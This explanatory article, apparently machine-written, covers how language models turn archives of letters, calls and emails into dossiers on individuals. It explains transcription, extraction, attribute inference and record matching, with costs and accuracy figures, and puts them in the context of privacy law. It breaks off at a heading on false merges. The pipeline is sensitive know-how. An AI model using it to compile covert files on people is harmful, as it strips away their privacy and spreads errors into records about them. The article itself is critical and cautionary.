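# Language models and the making of dossiers from archives

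## What a dossier from an archive is, and why effort used to protect people

A dossier is a file of facts about one person, gathered from many sources. Secret police, credit agencies and employers kept dossiers long before computers, but they had to pay people to read, copy and sort the material. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the reading. They can identify whom an old email, scanned letter or recorded call concerns and what it reveals, and other software can sort the results into a file on each person. The raw material is an archive, a store of documents, messages, images or recordings that nobody organised by person, and most long-established institutions have one.

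### One archive, before and after

Suppose a town council has kept twenty years of correspondence, some 600,000 letters and emails and 30,000 hours of recorded phone calls. A clerk wants to know about one resident, Joan Pickard, a council tenant at 14 Mill Lane. The housing database has her tenancy and her rent payments. A search of the email system for "Pickard" returns seventy messages, about half of them from a garage owner of the same name who is fighting the council over parking permits. The older letters are scanned images without searchable text, and the call recordings are labelled only by date and time. After an afternoon, the clerk knows that Pickard rents from the council, once complained about a blocked drain and opposed a change to a bus route. To learn more, the clerk would have to read every letter and email and listen to every call. At two minutes per letter or email, and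 with the calls playing at normal speed, that would take 50,000 hours, or about thirty-one years of full-time work.

Now suppose the council transcribes the calls with software and gives every transcript, letter and email to a language model. The clerk opens a page headed "Pickard, Joan". In 2008 she asked to pay her rent late because her husband had lost his job. In 2012 she phoned to ask whether the refuse crew could fetch the bins from her door during her chemotherapy. In 2014 a neighbour wrote about shouting at number 14 and a police car outside. In 2015 Joan asked the housing office to take her husband off the tenancy and to give nobody her new phone number. In 2019 a daughter with a different surname wrote that her mother was becoming forgetful. The page also includes a threatening letter about parking permits, which the garage owner wrote.

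Pickard gave most of this to council clerks herself, one piece at a time, because each clerk needed that piece to do something for her.

Extraction and entity resolution produced the page. Extraction turns a passage into fields such as name, date, address, event and source. Letters and calls need it because they are unstructured data, meaning text, images or sound without the fixed fields of a table. Entity resolution decides which records refer to the same person, for instance that the "Mrs Pickard" of the bins call, the "J. Pickard" of the rent letter and the unnamed mother in the daughter's letter are one woman. The parking letter is there because of a false merge, an error that puts one person's records in another person's file. The clerk would notice the error only by opening the original letter.

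The clerk chose Pickard beforehand and for a reason, which makes this targeted profiling. Bulk profiling means making a file on everyone in the archive. The two are similar in an unsorted archive, because nobody can be sure which letters mention Pickard without reading them all. A model that has read them all to find the ones about her has also done the reading needed to profile every other tenant. Searching for her surname first would reduce the reading, but it would miss the daughter's letter.

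The model extracts facts by predicting text. It estimates how probable each possible next token is, as Du, Li and colleagues explain in *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025); a token can be a character, a piece of a word or a whole word. A program gives the model the letter and a list of fields to fill. The model then writes the values one token at a time, and each new token depends on the letter, the list and what the model has already written. If a letter dated May 2008 mentions a husband "laid off after Easter", the model is likely to fill the event field with "husband lost job, spring 2008", even though no one wrote a rule for converting Easter to a date. An ordinary program stores the answer as a row in a table. Because the model writes what is probable, it can also fill in an address that the letter doesn't give, and the table doesn't show that the address is a guess. A careful system therefore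 links every field to the passage that supports it.

### What file-keeping took before

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, compiled its dossiers by hand. In 1989 it had 91,000 employees and 189,000 unofficial informants in a country of some 16.4 million people, or roughly one employee for every 180 residents. That ratio overstates the clerical effort, since some employees guarded politicians or checked passports at the border. BStU's *About the Archives*, a description by the agency that formerly kept the Stasi's records, counts 111 kilometres of documents, of which about 51 kilometres are indexed by person. The holdings include informants' reports, summaries of tapped conversations and some 12 kilometres of file cards from about 5,700 card indexes. The Berlin tourist office, visitBerlin, puts the number of cards at around 41 million. These are only the records that survived,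 as the Stasi destroyed a huge number of its files.

Stasi informants and the people who summarised wiretaps did the extraction, and whoever filed the cards did the entity resolution. The work was slow, but it still covered a great many people. According to the German Federal Archives' page *Stasi Records Archive*, more than 1.5 million people have gained access to their files since 1992. Effort protects people only if the watcher is unwilling to pay for it, and the East German state was willing.

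Computers first made dossiers easier to compile from data that was already in tables. In the 1970s New York State kept a central computer file of the names and addresses of everyone who obtained certain drugs on prescription. Each row in such a file has a name field and an address field, so data-linking software can join it to matching rows in another table. Police forces and marketers have used programs of this kind for decades. These programs could not use a letter from Pickard's daughter until a person had typed its contents into the fields of a form. Keyword search can search text, but it matches words, not meanings. A search for "cancer" misses a caller who says "chemo" and returns every leaflet the council sent out about cancer screening.

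### Practical obscurity

American law calls the protection that this labour gave "practical obscurity", a term from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI held "rap sheets", summaries of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the matters of public record in the sheet on Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had described as dominated by organised crime figures. They argued that because these facts were already public, Medico's privacy interest in the compilation was close to zero.

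The Court ruled against them without a dissent. Someone who searched courthouse files, county archives and police stations across the country might find the same facts, but the justices saw "a vast difference" between that search and a single computerised summary. They reasoned that the government would not have paid to prepare and index the sheets if the items in them were freely available. They also noted that a computer keeps what people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turns 80, the age at which the FBI discarded the sheet. The government's lawyers called what Medico stood to lose "practical obscurity", meaning the protection people have when facts about them are available but hard to find and combine.

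The opinion already describes some of the errors of modern dossiers. The Court noted that rap sheets sometimes contained information about other people with similar names, which is a false merge. It also cited an earlier case about disciplinary summaries at the Air Force Academy, where former colleagues might recognise a cadet from the details even after the Academy had removed the name. Linking an unnamed or pseudonymous record to a named person is called deanonymisation.

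The ruling protects less than the phrase suggests. The justices interpreted one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the statute that lets the public request government records, and did not decide the constitutional question. The ruling also limits only release to outsiders. Medico's record stayed obscure to reporters, neighbours and employers but never to the FBI, which had already compiled it and went on using it. Pickard's position is worse than Medico's because the body that wants the file on her is the archive holder, the organisation that keeps the archive and decides who may search it. Obscurity also had a drawback, because the press lost a way to check on Medico, an officer of a defence contractor who had allegedly had improper dealings with a congressman.

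### Facts that are harmless one by one

The Court also wrote that a compilation can affect privacy in a way that "outstrips the combined power of the bits". Later cases built on this to develop what lawyers call the mosaic theory, the idea that facts harmless one by one become intrusive when somebody puts them together. Law professor Orin Kerr's *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) traces the theory's entry into constitutional law to a drugs case, *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police had tracked Antoine Jones's car by GPS for twenty-eight days and collected over 2,000 pages of locations. Until then, courts had asked whether each step of an investigation, taken separately, was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Under that approach no single GPS reading was a search, because anyone can see a car on a public road. The appeals court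 held that tracking the car for the whole month was a search, and cited the rap-sheet decision as precedent. Judge Douglas Ginsburg gave the example of a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, which reveals little until she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later.

David Sentelle, another judge on the same court, disagreed. In a dissent that Lawfare quotes, he put the privacy value of one observed journey at zero and added, "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." This objection works only if the value of each part is fixed, but in Ginsburg's example the second trip changes what the first one reveals. Kerr's objection holds up better. He grants that the worry is legitimate but argues that courts could not apply the theory coherently, because they would have to decide how long is too long, which methods count, and whether to add together the work of different officers,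 and the technology would be obsolete before they finished.

When the Supreme Court reviewed the case in 2012, it decided on other grounds, though five justices showed sympathy for the mosaic approach. Justice Samuel Alito, quoted by the legal site JD Supra, observed that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because long surveillance was difficult and costly. This is another form of practical obscurity. In June 2026 the Court went further, holding in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search even when they obtain only about two hours of phone location data. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the majority refused to make protection depend on duration, so the justices did not have to decide how much data makes a mosaic. Just Security's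 *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the decision does not settle whether the government may simply buy such data from brokers. The decision also offers little to Pickard, whose council obtained her letters lawfully years ago. Data protection law deals with her case more directly.

The mosaic idea is still used to describe harm, despite doubts about it as a legal test. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) applies it to software agents that combine posts from unrelated public websites into a pattern that no single source contains. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) extends it to chains of events, such as when a person confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. The paper calls such harm compositional, because a reviewer who looked at any one step would rightly find nothing wrong with it. Transcribing calls, tagging letters by subject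 and removing duplicate contacts are all ordinary office work. A reviewer could approve each of these jobs at the council without ever seeing the page on Pickard.

### Schneier's prediction

In his 2023 essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that language models in particular were likely to change this. He distinguished surveillance, which collects data about people, from spying, which means understanding what they say. A private detective who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one who spies on you bugs your home and reports what you said. Phones, payment cards and apps made it practical to put everybody under surveillance, but spying still took a lot of labor because somebody had to listen. Censors could block posts that contained particular words,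 but that method was crude and easy to get around.

Schneier expected summarising software to remove that limit. Schneier conceded that the tools made mistakes, but pointed out that human listeners do too and can't be copied a million times. Once organisations can search saved conversations by meaning, they can find out who discussed a topic last month, or whom a person confides in, even if they had no suspect in mind when the recording began. Schneier expected governments to do this because they already practise mass surveillance, and companies to do it because advertisers would demand it.

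This forecast could prove wrong in several ways. Models might read badly, institutions might hold back, and a wrong file, however easily made, may be worth less than no file. By late 2026, the evidence on how well models read is mixed. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tested models on simulated population records for Allentown, Pennsylvania, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Most models named people whom the records did not support. A few of the most capable could link identities across providers, reconstruct someone's day and hold back when the evidence was thin, but in some cases even these treated presence near an incident as participation in it. The paper concludes that such models can assist an investigator but cannot replace one. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because mass spying of the kind Schneier described needs only a low-effort first pass, which would multiply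 such mistakes. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that more than 100 New York Times journalists have used to query about three million pages of government files.

Models can also guess at things nobody wrote down, though there is more reason to doubt these guesses. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports on a tool that drew inferences about people from their phones, 8.5% of them about medical conditions. Some of the inferences were wrong, but they were often more accurate and more specific than the advertising industry's. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) warns against believing that AI can infer anything about a person from any data, and attributes part of that belief's appeal to grandiose claims from AI researchers. Schneier's prediction does not depend on that belief, because dossiers can also include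 what people say outright. Pickard's file, for example, includes her chemotherapy because she mentioned it on the phone.

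## Reading scans, recordings and messages into records about people

The page on Joan Pickard started out as paper, sound files and emails. Software turned all three into text, cut the text into passages, extracted fields from each passage and linked every field to the line that supports it. Errors accumulate across these steps. If transcription garbles one name in ten and extraction misses one in ten of the rest, the finished records contain 81% of the names, with no sign that the other 19% are missing.

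### Page images to text

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. Traditional OCR engines work mainly from the shapes of the letters. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, predict each word from both the image and the words before it, so they can fill in a smudged word from context, though sometimes wrongly.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested both kinds on 175 pages from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of over three million pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only software they could run on their own machines, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of characters a corrector would have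 to insert, delete or change, divided by the length of the correct text.

The open-weight model Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median error rate, 1.72%, compared with 11.86% for Tesseract, a widely used older engine. Qwen's mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on a minority of pages. On such pages, the models skipped blocks of text or repeated one token over and over. The traditional engine DocTR had a slightly lower mean, 10.23%, but it got a quarter of the words wrong on the median page, while Qwen got one in twenty wrong.

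Models read handwriting less accurately than print. *CHURRO* (2025) collected nearly 100,000 historical pages in 46 language groups. The best commercial model it tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced text that was 80.9% similar to the correct version for print and 63.6% for handwriting. A small model trained on such pages reached 82.3% and 70.1%, and was 15.5 times more cost-effective. The pages span 22 centuries, so models should read a council's typed letters more accurately than this.

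Some systems attach a confidence score to each line. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes one such system for scanned volumes of local history. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the line's n tokens, exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n), and the system also keeps the lowest single probability. The lowest value matters most for names. If nine tokens in a ten-token line have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a smudged surname, has 0.40, the line still scores 0.90, and only the minimum shows that the surname is doubtful. Gardella and colleagues leave open whether models give low probabilities to the words they invent. If they don't, neither number will flag those words.

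Transcribing a page costs a few cents at most. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) assumes that a frontier model costs $15 to $50 per million tokens of output, which puts the cost of transcribing its 16 billion tokens of old newsprint at $250,000 to $800,000. At those rates, a typed letter of 500 words, or roughly 700 tokens, costs 1 to 3.5 cents. A smaller model on rented hardware is far cheaper. The system in *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) took 0.89 seconds a page on a third of an Nvidia H100 chip when it processed many pages at once. If the whole chip rents for $3 an hour, that is less than a tenth of a cent a page.

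Human labor remains the main expense. Experts on the same project took 2 minutes 15 seconds to correct each page of a commercial OCR program's output, which costs 75 cents at $20 an hour. *Predicting the Past* (2025) estimates that typing a single value from each of 353,973 scans of property records would cost $24,789, or 7 cents a scan, and that adapting OCR software to do it would cost $5,568.

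### Recordings to text

Speech recognition works similarly, with sound in place of the image. The model writes the words that best fit both the audio and the sentence so far. On a poor phone line, Pickard, Packard and Picard sound almost alike, and the model tends to choose the most common spelling. When OpenAI opened its Whisper transcription model to developers in 2023, it charged 36 cents per hour of audio.

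A call also needs diarisation, which separates the speakers. The software cuts the recording into short stretches, represents the voice in each stretch as a list of numbers, and groups stretches with similar numbers. The transcript then labels the speakers "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", and a name appears only if somebody says it. Suppose the clerk says "So he's moved out", the caller, Pickard, answers "No", and the software wrongly attributes both lines to her. An extraction model may then record that Pickard said her husband had moved out.

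The accuracy of speech recognition can also depend on the speaker's accent. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites earlier audits in which commercial speech recognisers did much worse on Black speakers. Later work suggests that those audits pushed vendors to improve, so an archive holder would have to test today's software on its own callers to see whether the gap remains.

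### One email, from text to record

A model accepts only a limited amount of text per request, so a program has to cut long documents into passages. If a careless cut separates "Mrs Pickard rang" from "she has left him", the model can't tell from the second passage who "she" is. Walia and colleagues faced this problem with police reports of up to 168 pages. Their tool, bc2, strips names and racial details from a report before a prosecutor reads it. It keeps a list of the people found so far and gives that list to the model with each new passage.

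An email is usually short enough to be its own passage. This invented one is the neighbour's complaint from Pickard's file, with the lines numbered by a program:

> From: R. Osei, 16 Mill Lane. Sent: Thursday 13 March 2014
> 1. There was shouting at number 14 again on Tuesday and a police car outside.
> 2. Joan says nobody was hurt.
> 3. Colin at number 12 reckons the husband has started drinking, but he says that about everybody.
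> 4. If that man parks across my gate once more I'll murder him.

The list of fields here asks whom a statement concerns, what happened, when, on whose word, and which exact words support it. A good result looks like this:

| About | Event | Date | On whose word | Supporting words | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, 14 Mill Lane | Shouting at home, police car outside | 11 March 2014 | R. Osei | "shouting at number 14 again on Tuesday" | 1 |
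| Joan, 14 Mill Lane | Nobody hurt | 11 March 2014 | Joan, through R. Osei | "Joan says nobody was hurt" | 2 |
| Joan's husband | Drinking | Not stated | Colin, through R. Osei | "reckons the husband has started drinking" | 3 |

The model worked out the date from the day Osei wrote and took the street from Osei's address. Line 4 produced no record because it describes no event. The next step, entity resolution, addresses whether this Joan is Joan Pickard.

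A program should find the line number by searching for the quoted words, because models are poor at counting positions in a text. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), small open-weight models averaged an F1 of 93% on one standard dataset, but Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 63% when it had to give each name's position. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported results that are right) and recall (the share of true results that the system finds).

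The list of fields also needs a value for information the source doesn't mention. *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements* (2025) includes a finished record of a student who struck a teacher with a brick. The field for economic losses is "false", with an amount of zero. A reader can't tell from the record whether the police ruled out losses or never mentioned them.

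### Fixed labels and lists in plain words

The older method of extraction, named-entity recognition, sorts words into fixed labels such as person, place, organisation and date. Developers label thousands of sentences by hand and train a model on them. To add a label for rent arrears, they have to label more sentences and train again. These tools can misread words such as "Will" and "Hope", which may be names or ordinary words. In *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025), a small pilot on such cases, the long-established toolkit NLTK found 85% of the words in people's names, 63% of those in place names and none of the dates.

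A language model needs only a new list, in plain words, of what to look for. Walia and colleagues compared two of their tools for removing names on 1,067 narratives from American police reports. Finding a name to delete is the same task as finding one to record. Their 2019 tool, which used named-entity recognition and hand-written text patterns, missed at least one name in 95.5% of the narratives. Their current tool, which gives GPT-4.1 a description of what to look for, missed at least one in 2.1%.

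The comparison exaggerates the gap because the researchers didn't tailor the older tool to each police force, as it required, and they improved the new tool's instructions on the same narratives they scored it on. But the need for tailoring was the obstacle to using the older tool, since California alone has about 600 police agencies. The wording of the list also matters. An earlier set of instructions for the new tool left names in 11.1% of narratives, and GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool running on the newer GPT-5.4, left them in 22.8%.

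### How often extraction is right

Patients' messages to their clinics are probably closer to the council's letters than police forms are. *EPPCMinerBen* (2026) tested how well models pick out the relevant passages in such messages. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) did something similar with research papers, and also compared handling documents together with handling them one at a time.

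| Material | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports: arrestees and their recorded race (Walia and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Patient messages (*EPPCMinerBen*) | Llama 3.3 70B | 58.7% | 89.8% |
| Patient messages | QwQ | about 79% | about 55% |
| Patient messages | A small model (3B) | 8.6% | 70.6% |
| Research papers, together (*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*) | Gemma 4 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
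| Research papers, one at a time | Gemma 4 | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Research papers, one at a time | GPT-5.4 | 60.5% | 72.5% |

The police figures come from 160 reports that people had labelled by hand. They are high partly because police forms often print an arrestee's details in labelled boxes. A file of 100 facts at that precision would still contain about eight wrong ones. The small model on patient messages found most of what it should have, but only because it copied out large parts of each message. Gemma 4 found far more when it read the papers one at a time, though its precision was slightly lower. A program that profiles people from separate letters also reads them one at a time, so its typical error will be to include too much in a file.

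Chat logs gave better results. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a model to pick out sensitive personal statements from 9,757 chatbot prompts, 5,928 of them real. They checked 200 by hand and found errors in 2.5%. That rate does not distinguish statements the model missed from those it got wrong.

The largest of these tests, reported in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), used 195,857 police narratives of road crashes in Texas. A model called Jev coded them by answering 27 questions about each. Jev gives a probability to each option that an analyst has drawn up and writes no text, so it cannot make up an address. Its F1 was 0.908 against 2,416 judgments by people who had not seen its answers. One of two frontier models scored 0.059 higher, and the other scored about the same as Jev. Cost depended on the number of questions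 and hardly at all on the length of the narrative. The same is true of the email above, whose record is longer than the message. At $15 to $50 per million tokens, a record of 250 tokens costs between 0.4 and 1.3 cents to write.

These scores depend on what the testers accept as the right answer. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compares six models with the official record of fatal crashes, but treats the results only as agreement, because human coders filled in that record from the full crash report and may have made mistakes or used details that the narrative lacks. The Texas test found that agreement with official fields understated how faithfully the model had coded the narrative. The median gap was 0.26 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When an inspector checks a dossier system against an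 existing database, the score therefore partly reflects how that database was made.

### Facts that nobody stated

Attribute inference means working out facts about a person that are not written anywhere in the archive, whereas extraction finds facts that are. For example, if a tenant asks the council not to phone between Friday evening and Saturday night, most readers would guess the tenant's religion. Language models guess in the same way, because certain words usually go with certain facts.

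Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, made the first large measurement of how well language models infer personal attributes from what people write. They took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes, including age, location and income. They then asked nine models to guess the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%) and worst on income (62.5%). In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. When the researchers removed every place name that a commercial tool could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. They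 estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human profilers.

Two choices raise these figures. The researchers drew the comments from 381 forums that they expected to reveal personal attributes, and they scored the models only on labels the human annotators were quite certain of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about people who had left enough clues. An archive also contains many people who left no clues, and the figure does not measure how often a model would label them anyway.

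Later tests on real posts gave a wider range. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) repeated the method on newly collected Reddit comments. GPT-4o was right 78.57% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.86%. Every percentage in the paper's results is a multiple of 1/70, which suggests the test used about 70 labels. If so, the two models differ by four answers.

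In *GraphProfiler* (2026), Khan, He and colleagues used 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users whose age and sex came from their own profile tags. They first filtered out comments that gave the answer away. Staab's method, which puts a user's whole history into one request, was right 92.1% of the time. AutoProfiler, a system of software agents from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), was right 57.0% of the time, mostly because it failed on long, messy histories and finished only 144 of the 208 users.

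Models infer personal attributes less accurately when the attribute has many possible values or there is little evidence. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), GPT-4o identified a user's broad occupation 67.62% of the time and a narrower category 56.13% of the time. A 2019 model given a few examples did slightly better on the broad categories. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a model given only the advertisements a person had been shown picked the right age bracket 41.18% of the time, about double the 20.84% it would have scored by always choosing the most common bracket. That may be accurate enough for an advertiser, but a dossier built this way would put most people in the wrong bracket. A file that mixes such guesses with stated facts should label the guesses.

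### How errors show in a finished record

Traditional OCR errors tend to be easy to spot, as when "Pickard" becomes "P1ckavd", but vision-language models make errors that look like facts. Gardella and colleagues found models adding names to lists of people, and replacing one person or country with another even where the page was clearly legible. In an archive of state surveillance, such an error can put someone on a list that never included them. Where the page was unreadable, most models wrote plausible words despite instructions to mark the gap. Different models wrote different words, so a reviewer can easily look for these errors by running two models and checking the scan wherever they disagree.

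A model can misread Osei's email in three ways. If it drops the negation in line 2, it records an injury. A reviewer can find such errors by listing every record whose supporting words include "nobody", "not" or "denies" but whose event field has no negation. If the model treats line 3 as fact, it records that Pickard's husband has a drinking problem, and the field for who made the claim either names Osei or stays empty. If it takes line 4 literally, it files a death threat under Osei's name. That record will probably look odd beside the rest of Osei's letters, but a clerk who searches for threats will see only the one line.

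Invented values are easiest to spot when the model must quote the source text that supports each one, because it will either give no quotation or give one that doesn't fit. They are also more common in fields that can't be left blank. If every record must have a date of birth, for example, some of the dates will be guesses.

Weaker results in some languages are hard to notice because each record looks normal. Surya, one of the OCR models that Gardella and colleagues tested, tended to turn unclear Spanish words into English ones. A council that tested its system only on English letters would miss this problem. It shows up only when someone compares groups, for example by checking whether files on Spanish speakers contain more misspelt names or fewer facts than other files.

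### Checking a record against its source

A program can catch some of these errors by searching the stored text for each quotation and discarding any it cannot find. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) measured the effect of this check in mimeo, a tool that builds files about well-known experts from their public work. Across eight runs, the check removed 41 of 311 extracted quotations, or 13.2%. Without the check, two of the 36 quotations in the output were invented, both attributed to living people; with it, none of the 34 were invented, though one still had the wrong source. Some of the 41 removed quotations may have been genuine, because the tool sometimes stores only an excerpt of a page.

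Kassis calls a quotation that passes the check "attested, not verified". A match does not establish who said the words or whether they support the claim beside them. Khan and colleagues tested whether the posts cited for each guess about a Reddit user supported that guess. A model acting as judge found that they did 69.4% of the time, against 16.9% for posts picked at random. Two people who checked 100 sets of posts, some cited and some random, agreed with each other on only 72%.

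Scanned archives add another weakness, because the program compares the quotation with the transcription, not the page. A name introduced by an OCR error will match perfectly. A person can catch the error only with a pointer to the image, such as the volume and page numbers in HistoRAG's answers. The check also does not catch rumour, because a record that Pickard's husband drinks can quote line 3 of Osei's email word for word.

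Human reading is therefore still necessary, and the Texas crash researchers offer a way to decide how much. Their model's probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Adjusting the probabilities against the human judgments cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. The researchers could then work out how many flagged records a person would need to read for each question and each year of data.

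## Deciding which records belong to the same person

Extraction leaves the council with many small records. The next step, entity resolution, is to decide whether the "Joan, 14 Mill Lane" in Osei's email is the Joan Pickard in the housing database, and to do the same for every other record in the archive.

### From records to files

Comparing every record with every other one takes too long, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. If the council's 600,000 letters and emails yield one record each, there are about 180 billion pairs. Software therefore starts by grouping likely matches, a step called blocking, and compares records only within a group. A group might contain records with the same surname, or with the same street and first initial. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, blocked 50,000 records on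 fragments of names, birth dates and postcodes, which cut 1.25 billion possible pairs to about 478,000. Software never compares a pair that blocking misses, so systems usually group the records in several ways. The daughter's letter has a different surname, so it would be grouped with Pickard's records only if something else matched, such as the address.

Most matching software scores each pair of records with a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, the method uses *m*, the probability that two records of the same person agree, and *u*, the probability that records of two different people agree. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*. Disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is close to zero for a reliable field. The software can estimate *m* and *u* without labelled examples by repeatedly sorting the pairs into probable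 matches and non-matches and recalculating both probabilities from the result.

Suppose the town has 40,000 residents. Before the software compares any fields, the odds that Osei's Joan is Joan Pickard are about 1 to 40,000. If 90% of the records about Pickard give her first name as Joan, and one resident in 200 has that name, a match on the name multiplies the odds by 180. If 80% of her records give her address as 14 Mill Lane, and one in 10,000 records about other people does too, a match on the address multiplies the odds by another 8,000. The odds are now 36 to 1, a probability of 97%.

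The garage owner's letter about parking permits is harder to match. Suppose it is signed "J. Pickard" and has no address. If ten residents have that surname, agreement on it multiplies the odds of a match by 3,600, and agreement on the initial multiplies them by about 9, giving a probability of 45%. If the surname were Smith and the town had 500 Smiths, the probability would be less than 2%. Software that ignores how common a name is would score the two cases alike, so Lam and colleagues adjusted for name frequency.

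These scores compare pairs of records, but a dossier needs a group. Clustering turns the pairs into groups, and the simplest rule puts two records in one file whenever a chain of matches connects them. One wrong match can then merge two files. *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code* (2026), which identifies the programmers behind accounts across a vast collection of software projects, describes how placeholder email addresses linked different people in this way. Blanking 91,432 of these addresses removed 403,635 links that depended only on a shared address. In the council's archive, the phone number of a care home or an advice centre could also join the records of different people.

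The remaining step is for a person to review the doubtful pairs. Some records take a reviewer much longer than others, and Lam and colleagues measure this by the effective number of plausible candidates, which is the exponential of the entropy of the match probabilities. A letter that two people are equally likely to have written has 2 effective candidates, and one with a 99% probability for one of them has about 1.06. They gave reviewers more of the ambiguous records and tested how few pairs reviewers could check and still estimate the share of true matches. Checking 7% of the pairs instead of 23% roughly doubled the overall error, and the estimates lost the most accuracy in the middle of the score range, where true and false matches mix. Even 7% came to about 33,000 pairs, for an archive of only 50,000 records.

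Checking identity matters more than checking any single fact. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles dossiers on medical researchers from databases and the public web. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, they point out that an error in the profile, the page that identifies the researcher, carries over to every publication and grant in the file.

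### What language models add

The Fellegi–Sunter method compares names as strings of letters. Dasanaike (2026) notes in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* that a common similarity measure gives "Robert" and "Roberta" a score of 0.97 out of 1, but "Robert" and "Bob" only 0.50. A language model learns from its training text that Bob is short for Robert. It can also use details that have no field of their own, such as a job, a relative or the date of an operation.

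*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tests the matching of records from sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians. Analysts at OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines such lists, had already judged whether the records in each pair concerned the same person or company. In one pair, both records name a Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The two have different identity numbers and different fathers, so they are different men, but the organisation's rule-based matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98, almost the highest possible.

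The rule-based matcher reached an F1 of 91.3%, and the best language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%. Most of the difference came from false merges. Among pairs that the analysts had judged different, the rules merged about 62% and GPT-4o about 4%. OpenSanctions had set its threshold low so that analysts would see nearly every possible match, and the rules did find 99.4% of the true ones. The models tended to miss true matches instead. They missed matches between names in different alphabets, and sometimes treated a one-day difference in dates as proof that two records concerned different people. Claude Opus 4.5 merged under 3% of the pairs judged different but missed about 8% of the true matches.

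These results probably overstate how well the models would perform on archives. A third of the pairs follow automatically from other matches and are always true matches, which raises every score. The researchers also told the models to answer "same" unless they found a contradiction, which is reasonable when 77% of the pairs match, as they did here. But in an archive, most candidate pairs are different people, and a short letter often contains nothing that could contradict a match, so the same instruction would produce many false merges.

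The older software is good enough for clean records in a single alphabet. Dasanaike compared two widely used Fellegi–Sunter programs, fastLink and Splink, with two newer tools. EnsembleLink combines small open-weight models with string comparison, and fuzzylink has GPT-5.2 label some of the pairs. One task was to link the records of North Carolina voters who had moved house, and another was to link names of people, organisations and places in six languages to their English forms. The table also shows how often each tool linked a record to the wrong person after Dasanaike removed the true match.

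| Test | fastLink | Splink | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who moved: F1 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Names in six languages: F1 | 5.5% | 3.7% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
| Voters with no true match: wrongly linked | 1.8% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Names in six languages with no true match: wrongly linked | 88.4% | 88.2% | 33.6% | 28.9% |

Even the best tool linked more than a quarter of the unmatched foreign names to the wrong name. Dasanaike also had an agent with web search review 100 links between names. The agent was right on more than nine in ten of the links it judged, but it reached no verdict on about a third of the 100. Most of those involved obscure names or names that several people or places share, which are the names that most need review.

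### The arithmetic of false merges

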